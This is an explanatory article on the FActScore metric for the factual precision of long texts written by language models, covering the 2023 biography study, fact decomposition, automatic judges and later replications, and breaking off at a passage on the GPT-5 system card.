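# FActScore and the finding that 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies were supported

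## Factual precision and the 2023 study of biographies

FActScore measures the factual accuracy of long texts written by large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A checker breaks a text into short factual statements, compares each one with a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that the source supports, called the text's factual precision. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on biographies. Its best-known result is that English Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in the biographies ChatGPT wrote. The paper also introduced an automatic version, the estimator, in which language models split the text and check the facts.

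### Why one verdict is not enough

A 150-word biography is usually partly right and partly wrong, unlike the answer to a question such as "In what year did she die?" In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

A writer with a 95% chance of getting each fact right, independently of the others, would produce a 35-fact biography with no errors about one time in six. Measurements of real models also show a gap between the accuracy of individual facts and of whole texts. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) scored five leading models on 5,891 subjects that all five described. The evidence supported 95.1% of the facts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 39.7% of its texts had no unsupported facts.

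An all-or-nothing rule also hides differences between bad texts and fairly good ones. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two biographies, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth. Both score zero under the rule. Some earlier researchers had added a middle label, "partially supported", but people disagree about where partial support begins, and counting facts one by one makes that decision unnecessary.

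### The formula and its assumptions

Let *M* be a language model, *X* a set of prompts and *C* the knowledge source, meaning the body of text against which the facts are checked. For a prompt *x*, the model writes a response *y*, and *A* with the subscript *y* is the list of atomic facts in it. An atomic fact is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Then:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

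$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

The first line gives the score of a single text, which is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts. The second line averages those scores over the prompts that the model answered, so it excludes abstentions.

FActScore averages the scores of individual texts, so a short text counts as much as a long one. If one biography has 9 of 10 facts supported and another has 15 of 30, the FActScore is the mean of 90% and 50%, which is 70%, although the source supports only 24 of the 40 facts, or 60%.

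Three assumptions stand behind the formula:

1. Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
2. All facts matter equally, so a wrong middle name costs as much as a wrong profession.
3. The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap with one another.

The definition is based on whether a source supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true in general. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately because they thought the right standard is whichever source the reader trusts. As a result, a true statement that is missing from the source counts as unsupported.

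The FActScore study used biographies because most biographical statements are specific and checkable, and Wikipedia because it covers people well and is mostly consistent. Both suit the task well but not perfectly. About 70% of disagreements between two checkers arose because the fact was open to real dispute. One example was "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". Wikipedia's page title calls him an inventor, but the page also explains that Alexander Graham Bell had built a metal detector some forty years before Fischer patented his. There were also inconsistencies within Wikipedia, such as a table that credited the producer of the film *Kick* with one award for a debut director while the text credited him with several.

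### The human study

Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They sorted candidates into 20 classes, based on five levels of rarity and four regions of the world, and sampled evenly across them. They measured rarity by the number of times Wikipedia mentions the person or the number of views the person's page gets, whichever was larger. People with a count below 100 were classified as "very rare", and those with 100,000 or more as "very frequent".

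The sample is spread evenly over 20 classes, with about nine people per class and 37 per level of rarity. It therefore includes as many very obscure people as famous ones, which is surely not the mix that ordinary users ask about. All the study's overall averages, including the 58.3%, describe this deliberately balanced set.

Three systems received the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by a person's name. InstructGPT was an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, ChatGPT was OpenAI's chatbot, and PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine. Annotators divided each biography into atomic facts, starting from a draft list generated by InstructGPT. A second group, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, then labelled each fact as supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the person. The work cost about 4 dollars per biography. Two people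 labelled the same text for a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

The first five columns of figures below come from Min and colleagues. The last two are recalculations from the same figures. All are percentages.

| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore | Score if irrelevant facts drop out | Score if abstentions count as zero |
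|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | **42.5** | 49.5 | 42.3 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | **58.3** | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | **71.5** | 85.4 | 64.9 |

PerplexityAI's result surprised the researchers, since a system with a search engine could in principle copy the right Wikipedia page and score 100%. They reviewed 30 of its unsupported facts by hand. In 13 of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. The biography of the baseball player Eric Hacker, for instance, described him as the International League's pitcher of the year, but Wikipedia lists him as pitcher of the week. Seven more were claims, such as a film role, that the full page should have mentioned if they were true. Five were matters of opinion, often copied from a quotation. Three were the checkers' mistakes.

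PerplexityAI attached a citation to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not indicate that a sentence was supported.

### What happens to irrelevant facts

Irrelevant facts count in the score's calculation, although the guidelines say that such a fact "should be removed from the bio without a validation step". The published score can be reproduced only by including them in the denominator: 50.0 / (50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) = 58.3%. An irrelevant fact therefore lowers the score as much as an unsupported one, even though nobody looked it up. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which rebuilds the method with open models, also says that in the released annotations, checkers skipped validation for facts they had marked as irrelevant.

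There is a decent case for counting these facts as misses, because many of them depend on an earlier false claim. One biography of the singer Ylona Garcia listed a television series in which, as far as Wikipedia shows, she never appeared, and then added that the series is a TV show. The second statement is true, but it is in the biography only because of the first. Giving credit for it would let a model raise its score by elaborating on its own false claims.

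This defence works well for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because nearly all of their irrelevant facts were of the dependent kind. It works less well for PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues found completely off-subject material in 24.7% of its biographies, against 0.5% for InstructGPT and 1.3% for ChatGPT, because it often copied search results whether or not they concerned the right person. In one example from the annotated data, a request for John Estes produced a sentence about the actor William Estes. Such material makes a biography worse because it is irrelevant, but the individual statements may all be accurate. Dropping irrelevant facts raises PerplexityAI's score by 14 points and the other two scores by 6 or 7, but the order of the three systems stays the same.

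### Precision falls as the text goes on

In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were much less likely to be supported than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues offered two explanations. Biographies open with nationality and profession, which appear often in training data, and cover obscure details later. Early errors may also lead to later ones.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tried to separate these causes, using GPT-4o and the same 183 names. They checked facts against Wikipedia first, then Google results. Precision fell from 94.5% when they asked for 100 words to 90.5% at about 500 words. They then replaced the original first sentence with a false one, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the text hardly changed (91.2%, against 90.8%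 with the original opening). The length of the preceding text also made no real difference. A 200-word section on a person's career scored about 92% whether a short or a long passage on early life came before it.

Precision did depend on how much the model had to write about one topic. Biographies that covered two topics at 200 words each scored 2 to 3 points higher than those that spent 400 words on a single topic. Zhao, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and fills the remaining space with less reliable ones.

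That seems right for GPT-4o. It is less certain for the 2023 systems, which made far more errors and whose irrelevant facts often followed up on a false claim. The labelling built some error propagation into those scores.

### Rare people

The rarity of the person had the largest effect in the study. ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest, and the 16% counts only the people it attempted to write about. Both figures are rough because there were only about 37 people at each level, but precision fell with rarity in all three systems.

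The precision of PerplexityAI, which uses search, also dropped by half in relative terms between common and rare people. This was unexpected because Kandpal and colleagues in 2022 and Mallen and colleagues in 2023 had found that, on short factual questions, models do worse on rare subjects but letting them look things up makes their accuracy robust to rarity. One plausible reason for the difference is that a short question needs only one passage containing the answer, while a biography needs enough material for a whole text. For an obscure person, a search may return little, or return somebody with a similar name.

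Wikipedia's pages on obscure people are short, so a model could state true things that the pages omit and have them counted as unsupported. Min and colleagues tested this by searching the whole web for 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of rare and very rare people. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention.

Three in 30 is far too few to explain the fall in precision. If 10% of the facts counted as unsupported in the 16% figure were really true, precision would rise to about 24%. Because the sample is small, a standard 95% confidence interval around 3 in 30 runs from about 2% to 27%. Even at 27%, precision would reach only about 38%, less than half of ChatGPT's score for famous people.

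Later checks suggest that 10% may be too low. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues reviewed the unsupported facts that three newer models had produced about 50 subjects, with web pages as the source, and found that 19% to 27% were not real mistakes. Missing evidence accounted for 11 to 16 percentage points of that, and errors by the automatic checker accounted for the rest. In the study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, three annotators with free use of the internet judged 786 facts from the biography task, and the automatic FActScore matched their majority view on only 70%. The researchers attribute this mainly to its reliance on a single Wikipedia page. For instance, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but that fact is on the film's page, not Flaherty's. A narrow source therefore lowers scores, perhaps by a good deal, but it would produce the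 rarity effect only if it lowered them much more for obscure people than for famous ones.

### Replications

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, come closest to testing that directly. They asked three models, GPT-5 and two small open ones, about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, sorted by Wikipedia page views. They left out very short pages, so that even the obscure subjects had something to check against. In English, precision fell from the popular to the middling to the obscure group in every domain and for every model. They then repeated the check with pages from a Wikipedia search added to the subject's own page. GPT-5's precision, in percent, came out as follows:

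| | Popular, own page | Obscure, own page | Popular, with search | Obscure, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74 | 50 | 66 | 53 |
| Disasters | 88 | 63 | 76 | 62 |
| Cars | 77 | 63 | 67 | 59 |

Adding pages as evidence barely raised the scores of obscure subjects. The gap between popular and obscure subjects shrank by nearly half, but almost entirely because the scores of popular subjects fell. They most likely fell because the checker uses only five paragraphs at a time, and text from the added pages displaced more useful paragraphs.

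In the same study, Braslavski and colleagues avoided the problem of thin pages with a simpler test, comparing the river lengths in the models' texts with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for popular rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, although obscure rivers are generally shorter. The smaller Llama model's typical errors were 84 km and 223 km.

*WildHallucinations* moved furthest from the original design. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues collected 7,919 names of people, places, products and other things that users had mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. Of these, 52% had no Wikipedia page. They tested 15 models and checked the answers against web pages. They estimated each name's rarity from the probability a language model assigned to it, which is a crude measure. Models without search did clearly worse on rarer names and on subjects without a Wikipedia page. Models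 with search lost less accuracy as names grew rarer, which is closer to the earlier short-answer findings than to PerplexityAI's result in 2023. But two search-based models from Cohere were less accurate on subjects without a Wikipedia page.

The rarity classes from the 2023 study still separate easy subjects from hard ones for a later model. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which studies a technique for reducing copyright risk, grouped biographies by these classes and found that Llama 3.1 70B's factual precision levels off much lower for rare and very rare people.

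All of these studies use how well known a subject is as a proxy for what a model has seen in training. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, measures exposure more directly, because its models learned only from synthetic text built on a known list of about 58,000 articles, mostly from Wikipedia. On subjects from the list, the largest model reached 82% precision and abstained on 20%. On 600 subjects outside it, all with Wikipedia pages that editors had rated as good, precision was 62% and the model abstained on 67%. A model of similar active size with ordinary web training had 81% precision on the same 600 subjects. This version of precision leaves out facts that the article neither supports nor contradicts, so gaps in Wikipedia cannot explain the drop. This comparison is the best evidence here that exposure in training drives the effect.

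*Beyond Questions* (2026) found that precision does not always rise with a subject's popularity. It divided subjects into three groups by the number of statements Wikidata holds about them. From the least to the most popular group, DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 37% to 48%, as the earlier work would predict, but Llama 4 Scout's stayed roughly flat and GPT-5.4's fell from 69% to 62%. GPT-5.4's coverage of the reference facts rose from 34% to 47%. It may have stated more facts about the popular subjects, including ones it was less likely to get right, much as GPT-4o did when the researchers asked it for longer biographies.

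## What counts as one atomic fact

To compute factual precision, a person or program first splits a text into atomic facts. The definition of an atomic fact doesn't specify how much counts as one piece of information, so people and programs can produce different lists from the same text, and these lists sometimes lead to different scores.

### Eight facts from one sentence

For the draft lists, Min and colleagues gave InstructGPT one sentence at a time, with worked examples and an instruction to break it into independent facts. The sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances named three shows and spelled out the abbreviation ASAP. It yielded eight facts:

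| No. | Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ylona Garcia has appeared in various TV shows | Supported |
| 2 | She has appeared in *ASAP* | Supported |
| 3 | *ASAP* stands for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| 4 | *ASAP* is a TV show | Supported |
| 5 | She has appeared in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| 6 | That series is a TV show | Irrelevant |
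| 7 | She has appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| 8 | *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | Irrelevant |

Wikipedia supports four of the eight facts, so the sentence scores 50%. If each show counted as one fact, the sentence would score 33%, because Wikipedia supports only the appearance in *ASAP*.

Across the study, human editors merged InstructGPT's facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so they evidently found the facts too small more often than too large. The estimator uses InstructGPT's list without this editing.

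### The same biographies under six decompositions

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the choice of decomposition method matters. They tested six methods on 6,000 biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of 12 models, and changed only the decomposition method. Four methods prompted a language model, and a fifth added a grammatical analysis of the sentence to the prompt. The sixth, PredPatt, uses grammatical rules to extract fragments, which a language model then rewrites as sentences.

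| Method | Facts per biography | DecompScore | FActScore, average of 12 models (%) | FActScore, ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 52.2 |
| Prompt by Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 52.1 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 50.7 |
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 51.4 |
| Russell–Davidson prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 48.2 |
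| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 36.8 |

Wanner and colleagues found that FActScore is sensitive to the decomposition method, but most of the spread comes from PredPatt, which produced garbled facts such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." On average, the five prompts give scores within 2.3 points of each other. The prompts that produce the fewest and the most facts, 20 and 43 per biography, have the same average score. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rank first and second under all five prompts, but some lower-ranked models swap places. The open model Alpaca 65B leads InstructGPT by 3.3 points with the original prompt and trails it by 0.4 with the WiCE prompt. Under PredPatt, GPT-4 drops from first to third.

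DecompScore, in the third column, is the researchers' measure of decomposition quality. It is the average number of facts per biography that a language model judges to be supported by the original sentence. A fact counts even if it is false, as long as the sentence stated it.

The method with the highest DecompScore draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which the simplest facts attribute a property to one thing or a relation to several. It also draws on philosophers who built on Donald Davidson's work and treat an event, such as a birth, as a thing with its own place and date. The method splits "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" into five facts: he was born, the birth was in Gongju, it was in South Korea, it was in 1967, and Gongju is in South Korea. Wanner and colleagues decomposed 21 sentences this way by hand and used them as examples in the prompt. The examples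 seem to matter more than the instruction, since two prompts with different instructions but the same examples gave nearly the same results.

More facts are not necessarily better, though. The editors in the 2023 study mostly went the other way and merged facts. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, also points out that a program could get a high DecompScore by paraphrasing the same fact over and over. Huang proposes three measures instead. Completeness is the probability that the facts together imply the original text, and correctness is the share of facts that the text implies. The third, semantic entropy, measures variety. It groups overlapping facts into clusters and computes

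$$-\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

where *P(C)* is the share of the facts that fall in cluster *C*. A program that returns the sentence unsplit does well on the first two measures but gets zero on the third. A program that invents unrelated facts has the opposite profile. The small model Llama 3.2 3B had by far the highest entropy in Huang's comparison, but only 11% of its facts followed from the text. Huang then trained a model of 0.78 billion parameters with the three measures as its reward. It reached 99.0% correctness and 93.7% completeness, against 94.8% and 95.7% for Qwen3-32B, a model about forty times larger.

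Wanner and colleagues also recommend deleting any fact that the original sentence does not support, because the error comes from the decomposition and not from the model that wrote the biography. With their own method, this removed only 1.2 of 43.5 facts per biography. With the original prompt, it raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%, but that of Alpaca 65B, which never declines to answer, only from 46.9% to 47.6%. ChatGPT probably gained more because its released texts include refusals, which the splitter had turned into "facts" that scored near zero.

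### One error, counted once or three times

Methods with similar averages can differ widely on a single sentence. For example, GPT-4 wrote a sentence about the mathematician John Nash that mentions his early aptitude for mathematics, his bachelor's and master's degrees from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, the institute's present name, and the year 1948. Wanner and colleagues print the list each method produced from it. The scores below are calculated from those lists, assuming the sentence contains exactly one error.

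| Method | Facts | Score if only the year is wrong | Score if only the institute is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 9 | 89% | 67% |
| Russell–Davidson prompt | 9 | 67% | 89% |

The original prompt adds one detail at a time: Nash earned the degrees, he earned them from Carnegie, and he earned them from Carnegie in 1948. The institute appears in three of the resulting facts and the year only in the last. In the Russell–Davidson list, one fact gives the institute as the source of the degrees and three give the year, one for both degrees together and one for each separately. The WiCE prompt puts the institute and the year into both facts about degrees, so an error in either detail lowers the score by half.

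Over thousands of biographies, such accidents probably largely cancel out, which would explain why the averages differ so little. They are a bigger problem when scoring a single text.

### Facts that lose their context

Decomposition can also hide an error. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a figure in American football. The model described one man with the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football figure's death year, 1970. Wikipedia supports each fact for one of the two men, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, although no such person existed.

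Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and gave models Wikipedia passages to write from. They also changed the metric. Their version, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one Wikipedia entry and checks the whole group against that entry alone. Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 texts per model:

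| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama falls behind Tulu once mixed identities count as errors. ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies for the different people.

These names were chosen to cause confusion. The 2023 study was less exposed to this problem because its estimator searches only the subject's own Wikipedia page, which excludes most namesakes. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by a ChatGPT-based checker and attributed 7% of them to missing context.

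Another remedy is to put the missing context back into each fact. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the example of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. If the claim that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships identified her only by name, a page about another Ann Jansson might seem to confirm it. But adding her birth date and club would make the claim harder to confirm, since few sources mention all of that. A "molecular fact" should therefore identify its subject unambiguously, in the wording that the most documents would support. To produce one, GPT-4 first judges whether several people share the name and what kind of detail would separate them, such as a profession. It then rewrites the fact with that detail.

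Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's data. Automatic checking was right on 68.7% of the plain atomic facts and 74.7% of the molecular ones. A simpler prompt that just asked for context reached 76.2%, but it often added too much of it. In a sample of 25 claims, the researchers judged 52% of the molecular facts both clear and minimal, against 16% from the simpler prompt. Of the claims that humans had marked as unsupported, the checker caught 22% in atomic form and only 39% in molecular form.

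Scoring atomic facts separately ignores the links between them, even when each fact's subject is identified perfectly. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that attributes Tokyo's population to the height of Mount Fuji. Both facts are true but the causal link is nonsense, and neither FActScore nor D-FActScore would penalise it.

### Text beyond biographies

Answers to open questions often contain links of this kind, as well as statements that nobody can check. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) examined SAFE, a fact-checking system that Wei and colleagues had built earlier that year on the original FActScore prompt. SAFE extracted "facts" such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number" from varied texts. A metric that tries to verify everything can penalise a model for giving advice or making a comparison.

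The VeriScore metric extracts only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. A language model reads one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "he" or "the album" with a name. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. GPT-4's answers contained about 2.1 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in creative stories.

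Three raters compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's on texts from eight sources, including biographies. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, the test favoured VeriScore. The researchers told the raters to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, and left out SAFE's final step, which removes irrelevant claims.

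Song and colleagues then compared 16 models on six kinds of factual writing, with a score that also rewards the number of supported claims. GPT-4o came first with an average of 66.5, and the best open model, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 58.5. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than Mixtral on biographies (52.7 to 47.6) but lower on history questions (49.8 to 51.1), so a ranking based on biographies alone may not hold for other kinds of writing.

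VeriScore is still used. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster metric built on it, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to write more accurately, uses VeriScore as its main measure.

Its weakness is that it produces longer claims. In a sample of answers to everyday questions, claims averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's facts, and a claim counts as supported only if every part of it is. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported and 3% contradicted. The rest were inconclusive, often because no source confirmed the connection between a claim's parts.

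### Partial credit for long claims

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep a claim's context while judging its parts separately. For example, VeriScore treats "France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments" as one claim, so a wrong year makes all of it unsupported. TriQua stores a core statement (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The checker receives all three parts together but marks only those that are wrong. Each part counts as one unit, so a wrong year makes only one of the three units unsupported. Repeated units count once.

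Liu and colleagues compared automatic and human scores for the 157 ChatGPT biographies from the 2023 study. With five language models as checkers, TriQua's average error per biography was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, a small but consistent improvement on VeriScore's 8.7 to 9.0. Scoring each TriQua claim as a whole raised the error to between 9.2 and 10.1 points, so partial credit helps. But the human scores come from the 2023 lists of atomic facts, so the comparison may favour methods that split text into similarly small pieces.

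Decomposition may not help with short claims. On a benchmark that supplies the evidence for each claim, Liu and colleagues got the best overall results by checking claims whole. With their largest Qwen model, whole claims scored 86.2 on F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, compared with 85.9 for TriQua. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. Huang found the same pattern on another benchmark, where the best checker reached 74.7% accuracy on whole claims, 73.3% on claims split by GPT-4, and 72.4% on claims split by Huang's own model.

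Both studies rejected a claim if any part failed, so mistakes by the checker added up. If a checker correctly accepts each true part 97% of the time, independently of the others, a true claim with five parts passes only 86% of the time. FActScore is less vulnerable because it averages over facts, so one wrong rejection in a 35-fact biography lowers the score by about three percentage points.

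## Deciding whether a fact is supported

Once a text is split into atomic facts, a judge must decide whether the knowledge source supports each one. In the 2023 study, people did this. The estimator uses a language model instead, and later studies have mostly used the estimator or a similar program.

### How the estimator judges a fact

The estimator divides the subject's Wikipedia page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the five that best match the fact. It then prompts a language model with those passages, the fact, and the question "True or False?" For this step, Min and colleagues mainly used ChatGPT and a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA with extra training in following instructions.

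The passages make a large difference. Without them, ChatGPT accepted 90.1% of the facts in its own biographies, while human judges accepted 58.3%.

Even when given passages, a model can misjudge a fact because of prior associations. LLaMA labeled the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as supported, probably because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. An optional second test catches some of these mistakes. Another model hides each token of the fact in turn and uses Wikipedia's text to estimate how likely that token is. The fact passes if the average likelihood is above a threshold. When the estimator runs both tests, a fact must pass both to count as supported.

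The researchers also tried turning each fact into a question and comparing the answers, but this worked less well. For example, to check that Oboh is an architect, the model generated a question about his job, got the answer "Vice President", and rejected the fact, even though both descriptions were correct.

### The error rate of "under 2%"

Min and colleagues report that the estimator's error rate is below 2%, meaning that its overall score for a model is within 2 percentage points of the human score. These are the scores, in percent, that each version gave the three systems from the human study:

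| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human checkers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| LLaMA with second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT with second test | 37.3 | 53.6 | 62.8 |

The claim is true only if a different version can be used for each system. LLaMA with the second test is off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT as judge is off by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 and 6.8 for the other two systems. LLaMA without the second test is within 0.1 points for PerplexityAI, but it overrates ChatGPT by 17 points and wrongly ranks it first.

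A new model has no human score to show which version works best, so the researchers advise running both of the better versions, LLaMA with the second test and ChatGPT without it. On this evidence, either version's score could be off by 5 to 10 points.

Automatic estimates of the differences between systems are also unreliable. Human checkers put PerplexityAI 29 points ahead of InstructGPT. The gap is 25 points with ChatGPT as the judge, and 20 or 21 points with LLaMA and the second test.

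The estimator's error was of similar size in a small trial outside biographies. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise ten research papers on language processing and checked the summaries against an archive of papers in that field. The estimator put the share of supported facts at 73.6%, compared with 66.2% from the researchers' own labels.

### Mistakes that cancel out

A judge can report an accurate percentage of supported facts even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose a text contains 100 facts and the source supports 58 of them. A judge that rejects 10 supported facts and accepts 10 unsupported ones still reports the correct 58%, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong. Another judge, whose only mistakes are accepting 7 unsupported facts, reports 65%. Its percentage is off by 7 points, even though it made about a third as many mistakes.

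Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well each judge finds the unsupported facts, using

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of rejected facts that are really unsupported and *R* is the share of unsupported facts that the judge rejects. In the example, the first judge scores 76 out of 100 and the second scores 91. The real judges scored as follows:

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
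|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every fact | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA with second test | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT with second test | 86.6 | 77.8 | 60.8 |

(The 58.3 in the top row matches ChatGPT's FActScore by coincidence.)

ChatGPT makes fewer mistakes on individual facts than LLaMA with the second test, but most of them are unsupported facts that it labels as supported, so its totals come out too high. LLaMA's mistakes in the two directions roughly cancel out on the biographies by InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The version that came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT is only 12 points better on F1 than a program that labels every fact unsupported. It is a decent way to estimate an average, but it is poor at identifying which sentence in a biography is wrong.

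Most of the remaining mistakes come from the evidence the judge is given. In 70% of the wrong ChatGPT verdicts the researchers examined, the five passages contained no direct evidence either way. For example, a checker may need to read the whole page to establish that an actor did not appear in a certain film. In another 17%, an irrelevant passage misled ChatGPT, which gave the right verdict when given only the relevant one.

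### The same texts under different judges

For OpenFActScore, Lage and Ostermann first tested four open models as judges on the biographies from the human study. ChatGPT's biographies scored 49.7% with Qwen as the judge, 56.7% with Llama 3.1, 60.0% with Gemma and 78.4% with Olmo. The biographies were the same each time, so the spread of almost 29 points comes from the judge alone.

They chose Gemma as the judge and Olmo to split the texts, and scored ten models on biographies that Min and colleagues had released, about 500 people who were not in the human study. Five of the ten are shown here, in percent:

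| Model | Original, ChatGPT as judge | Original, LLaMA with second test | Olmo and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

The new scores have a correlation above 0.99 with both sets of original scores. This doesn't show that the scores themselves agree, because subtracting 20 points from every score would leave the correlation unchanged. A high correlation is also easy to get when the models' scores range from 17% to 73%. Lage and Ostermann say that the ranking also stays the same. This is true when ChatGPT is the original judge, but with LLaMA and the second test, ChatGPT leads GPT-4 by half a point.

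The estimator can therefore distinguish a model near 70% from one near 50%, as long as both scores come from the same splitter, judge, source and list of people. It can't distinguish models that are only a few points apart. Scores from different setups are not comparable. For example, GPT-4's 50.1% in the last column is ten points below ChatGPT's 60.4% in the middle column, although GPT-4 is level with or ahead of ChatGPT whenever the setup is the same.

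### Checking facts on the web

Changing the knowledge source can matter as much as changing the judge. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced LongFact, a set of questions, written by a language model, that ask for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. Many of the answers can't be checked against a single Wikipedia page, so their fact-checker, SAFE, searches the web. It splits an answer into facts, rewrites each one to replace vague references such as "he", and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. It then runs five Google searches per fact and judges it from the results.

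Zhao, Liu and colleagues also tested SAFE against their three annotators with web access, and SAFE matched the majority verdict on 84.5% of the facts. The researchers' own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and makes one query per fact, did better. They found that SAFE's five searches often returned duplicates and that short extracts from web pages often lacked context.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured the effect of the source directly. They checked claims in biographies written by a small Llama model and versions of it with extra training, first against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and the models' ranking changed.

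It is hard to say which source gives the truer score. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them. Among the claims they agreed on, the web-based checker was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So even the web-based scores are probably too low, and the Wikipedia-based ones are probably lower still. Because the two researchers disagreed on 22% of the claims, a machine's disagreement with a single human label is also weak evidence that the machine is wrong.

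### GPT-5 and a judge that browses

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes a different way to check answers to the FActScore prompts. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, lists the claims in an answer that are relevant to the prompt. Copies of o3 with a web browser then check the claims in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure.

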